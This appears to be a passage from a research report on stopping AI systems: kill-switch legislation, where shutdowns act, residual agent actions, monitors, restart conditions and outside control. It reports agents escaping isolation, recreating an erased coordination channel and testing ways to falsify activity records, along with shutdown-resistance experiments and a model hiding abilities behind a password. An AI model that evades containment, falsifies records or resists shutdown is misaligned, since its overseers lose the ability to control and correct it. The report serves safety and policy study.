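Stopping an AI service can harm the people who depend on it, even when the stop is justified. In June most customers could presumably switch to another model, but a hospital or water company that had built its operations around one system might not be able to. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without the AI, and finds that no existing law does this. The bill's provisions on backup systems have a similar aim, but they leave the choice to the Secretary and apply to AI companies, not to the organisations that rely on them.

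The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a sharper attack. It opens with a scenario in which an AI system locks its human controllers out of its servers and then attacks air traffic control. Ordering the company to stop the system would then achieve nothing unless the company could do so by a means the AI could not reach. The bill requires the ability to stop the system, but does not say that this ability must be independent of the AI. The title's stronger claim, that a switch would cause the disaster, is harder to accept as a general rule. A shutdown channel could attract attackers, though, and Perez recommends verifying the identity and authority of anyone who sends a stop command.

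Cutting the electricity is a less dependable last resort than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. They would have to find the computers first, and backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. The paper also criticises current proposals for focusing on who decides rather than how to carry out the decision. That criticism applies only partly to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires AI companies to have a working technical means of carrying out the decision but doesn't require this of the owners of the buildings or the power supply.

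*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdown with the safety instrumented systems of refineries and chemical plants. Shutdown under the bill would only slightly resemble these systems, which act automatically, because the Secretary would have to establish what happened, consult two other officials and send an order. This procedure suits a dangerous product that will still be in service a week later, but it is too slow for an attack that lasts a few hours.

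### Status of the bill and its rivals

The House referred the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Congress had not passed it when Perez completed the study in October. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every version of it under their control, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

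Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act. It would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let companies keep developing such systems if they can stop them. Klaassen and Frazier cite the Sanders and Casar bill as a sign of lawmakers' concern about catastrophic risks.

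## Which engineering lessons carry over to AI

The stop button in the EU AI Act comes from machinery and suits some systems much better than others. Perez compares an escalator, a process plant, a railway and an AI agent by asking four questions about each.

| | What can a stop halt? | Who may stop it? | What evidence justifies a stop? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger people can see | Anyone's |
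| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond limits set in advance | Trained operators and officials |
| Railway | A train, with effects on other trains | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also decide | Signals defined in rule books, which must reach someone able to act | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Parts of the system, in several places | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, on evidence the system may distort | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

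The plant and the railway are hard to stop for different reasons, and an AI agent can be hard to stop for both reasons at once. A capable agent can also work around the stop, whereas a train resists it only through its momentum.

The last row describes an agent that several companies run together. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers controls most of the parts itself, so its position is closer to a plant operator's.

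### The model and the program around it

A language model only produces output. If it writes a request to send an email, a program with access to the account must carry out the request before the email is sent. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown also needs a program to carry it out. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. They can also stop the computers that run the program or the model.

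Perez lists six places where a stop can act:

| Where the stop acts | Limits | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The program may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| The server running the program | Someone can start the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
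| The servers running the model | The program continues, with commands already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | Export rules cover who acquires them, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Logs may be damaged, and effects elsewhere remain | Utility or data centre |

The agents in the July intrusion coordinated through a shared software service, which Perez counts as a further place to interrupt them. Interrupting them there would have required keeping the channel closed. According to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt the overloaded service, and the agents set up another.

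The distinction between model and program is useful only while the program limits what it will carry out. If the program runs any code the model writes, the model can in effect start other programs.

### What a halted agent leaves behind

An agent may have scheduled jobs, queued messages or delegated tasks before anyone stops it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent queues a message and makes a reservation with another company. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process end. All three steps succeed, but another program can still pick up the message and complete the transaction.

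Deleting that other program would be a poor remedy if it also does legitimate work for someone else. Zhu and Wang instead propose withdrawing the original authority and having every receiving service refuse new actions that depend on it. The operator must then account for whatever the services had already accepted. If information is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and it never counts as a successful stop just because time has passed. The guarantee covers only services that take part. In their small test suite, cancellation alone did not stop an already scheduled action, but a block at the receiving service did.

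*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking an agent's permission prevents it from retrying a request but does not show whether the service completed the first attempt. An agent can also leave other agents running when stopped, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that interrupting a supervising agent also interrupt the agents it has launched.

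Whole AI systems can also go on influencing people's behaviour and decisions after their owners withdraw them, as *AI Debris* (2026) points out.

### Independence from the agent

A press needs protection that still works when its controller fails. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies this principle to robots, whose interlocks and emergency stops should work even if the model, the network or the coordinating software fails.

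Software agents often lack this separation. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions in six open-source frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. Five could pause an action to wait for a person's approval, but all five could let another action from the same step go ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not show up.

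Khan's remedy is to put a gate outside the framework and require every action to pass through it. The gate blocked all the measured failures, but it cannot block an action that takes another route. Ruling out other routes is easier for a press with one power supply than for an agent with access to dozens of services.

Several AI monitors may also share the same blind spots, just as a plant's sensors can fail from a common cause. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) holds that a second checker adds protection mainly because its pattern of errors differs from the first's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people must investigate whether safeguards are independent, rather than infer it from how many there are.

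Lu and Bengio propose a monitor, out of the agent's reach, that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. This addresses a real problem, since about 7% of the agents examined after the July intrusion had tested a way to falsify their activity records.

### A safe state for unfinished work

An agent that stops halfway through paying a company's staff leaves some of them unpaid, and restarting the job from the beginning could pay others twice. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent should finish, cancel or hand to a person.

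*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points to the "safe modes" of other industries, in which a system does less but stays within safe limits. For example, an agent might still be able to read records but not change them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual version, in which the parties agree in advance on terms that let them narrow an agent's authority where ending it would cause heavy losses.

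Perez also suggests delaying irreversible effects, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. This gives people time to intervene, but some actions are dangerous to delay.

The harder cases involve systems outside the agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover. As at Lac-Mégantic, the safe state has to include any systems that depended on the one that stopped.

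### Testing the stop

Engineers can test the program's stop functions much as they test a valve. Khan did not need a model for the main measurements, because the faults were in the frameworks. A test should therefore give the same result each time, and developers can repeat it after every software change.

Testing whether a model will accept a stop is harder. If it complies in all of 3,000 independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times. But this holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system stays the same. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that changes in software, permissions or surroundings can make the original test evidence outdated.

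Regular testing carries over well to the stop mechanism, but much less well to the model's cooperation. Unlike a valve, a model can conceal what it is able to do. Perez cites a demonstration in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless someone supplied a password. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) also emphasises that good results for single agents do not show how a group will behave.

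### Permissions that expire

A plant's bypass permit limits how long a protection stays off. Published proposals for AI agents mostly apply such time limits to access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours narrow, short-lived permissions and a new approval whenever an agent's tools change. Otherwise an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any change to its code.

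Perez describes a hardware version in which processors keep working only while someone renews their authorisation. The processors stop by default, but the protection depends on who grants the renewals and what evidence they rely on.

Expiry also has little effect on work that an agent has already handed over. Permissions that look safe separately can together allow more than was intended. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an agent allowed to buy one item delegates the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Preventing this requires a shared count of purchases as well as an expiry date.

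AI developers also use bypasses in the ordinary sense when they reduce safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI did this in the test that led to the July intrusion. It relied on isolation as the substitute protection, and the isolation failed. A plant's permit system would have required someone to approve that substitute before the test began.

### Conditions for restarting

Aviation regulators have more than once required a repair before grounded aircraft could fly again. Besides the 737 MAX, Perez cites the Boeing 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 after two battery incidents. Flights could resume once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. The order set no date for the aircraft's return and did not require investigators to finish their work first.

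No AI law contains such a procedure, although the return of Fable 5 followed a similar course. Perez proposes that every emergency stop order state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests checkpoints for a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. At each checkpoint, developers would have to make a positive case for safety before moving to the next stage.

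A repair to an AI system is harder to verify than a battery replacement. Anthropic could test whether its new classifier blocked the reported technique, but no test could show that it blocked every other technique. An agent may also carry the cause of a failure into its next run. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) says recovery should cover the agent's memory, permissions, saved plans and shared files, and that investigators should preserve the evidence before deleting anything.

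Few developers explain publicly how they would do this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public descriptions of agents and related research and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in two of them. Some of the systems may have unpublished procedures.

### Is outside control enough?

The case for relying on outside controls is that they work whatever the system is trying to do. A press guard does not depend on the press working correctly, and a model without credentials, connections or processors cannot act, however capable it is. Khan's gate blocked unapproved actions in the same way whether they came from an ordinary task or from instructions an attacker had planted. Outside controls also don't require knowing what a model really prefers, which nobody can yet establish reliably.

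The best evidence for this view would be controls that hold while successive, more capable models try to break them. Hugging Face's response in July offers some support because it did not depend on the agents' cooperation, but the same agents had already escaped OpenAI's isolation. Supporters can fairly reply that the isolation had a flaw, so it was never a control the agents could not alter. But people may discover such flaws only after a system has used them.

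Conitzer explains why containment might fail even without a software flaw. A useful system needs some way to communicate, and it could use text messages to persuade a person to change its surroundings. People watching for dangerous behaviour may also not know what to look for. On this view, a sufficiently capable system must itself accept being stopped. Accepting shutdown, as researchers originally defined it, also includes passing the shutdown on to any systems the agent has created, which would help because nobody else may know that those systems exist.

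Nobody knows how to guarantee such acceptance, which weakens this position. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls the acceptance paradoxical because the system must accept constraints it could overcome. A capable system might come to endorse those constraints through its own reasoning, but that is not yet a safeguard. Acceptance can also go too far. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

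Resistance that persisted after clear instructions and grew with capability would favour this second view, especially if containment kept failing. Present evidence is mixed. Thorstad points out that the best-known shutdown experiment used one kind of task, with no significant harm at stake. In a follow-up, resistance disappeared when researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic situations in which the motive of resisting shutdown led to misbehaviour about 16% of the time. That rate was among the lowest for the motives tested, but it would be far too high for a safety device. None of these results shows what much more capable systems would do.

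Perez puts more weight on institutions. A stop achieves nothing if nobody has a duty to use it, or if the person who sees the danger cannot reach the companies that control the system. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez finds no law that requires companies sharing an AI deployment to cooperate in stopping it. Their customers are also in a weaker position than airlines, which don't build their aircraft but have the engineers and flight data to challenge the manufacturer.

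This view gains support whenever investigators find that a stop was available but nobody used it, as in many of the cases in Perez's incident study. It is weaker for cases involving physical harm or AI agents, where the technology needed to stop the system was more often missing. Perez accepts that a law cannot create a reliable stop just by requiring one.

The July intrusion lends some support to both sides, since either better isolation or agents that kept to their assigned task might have prevented it. According to Lu and Bengio, OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in May but did not recognise the wider risk, and the tests continued until security monitoring led to a broader investigation on 19 July. Halting the tests in May would have required someone who understood the warning and had the authority to act on it, but no new technology.
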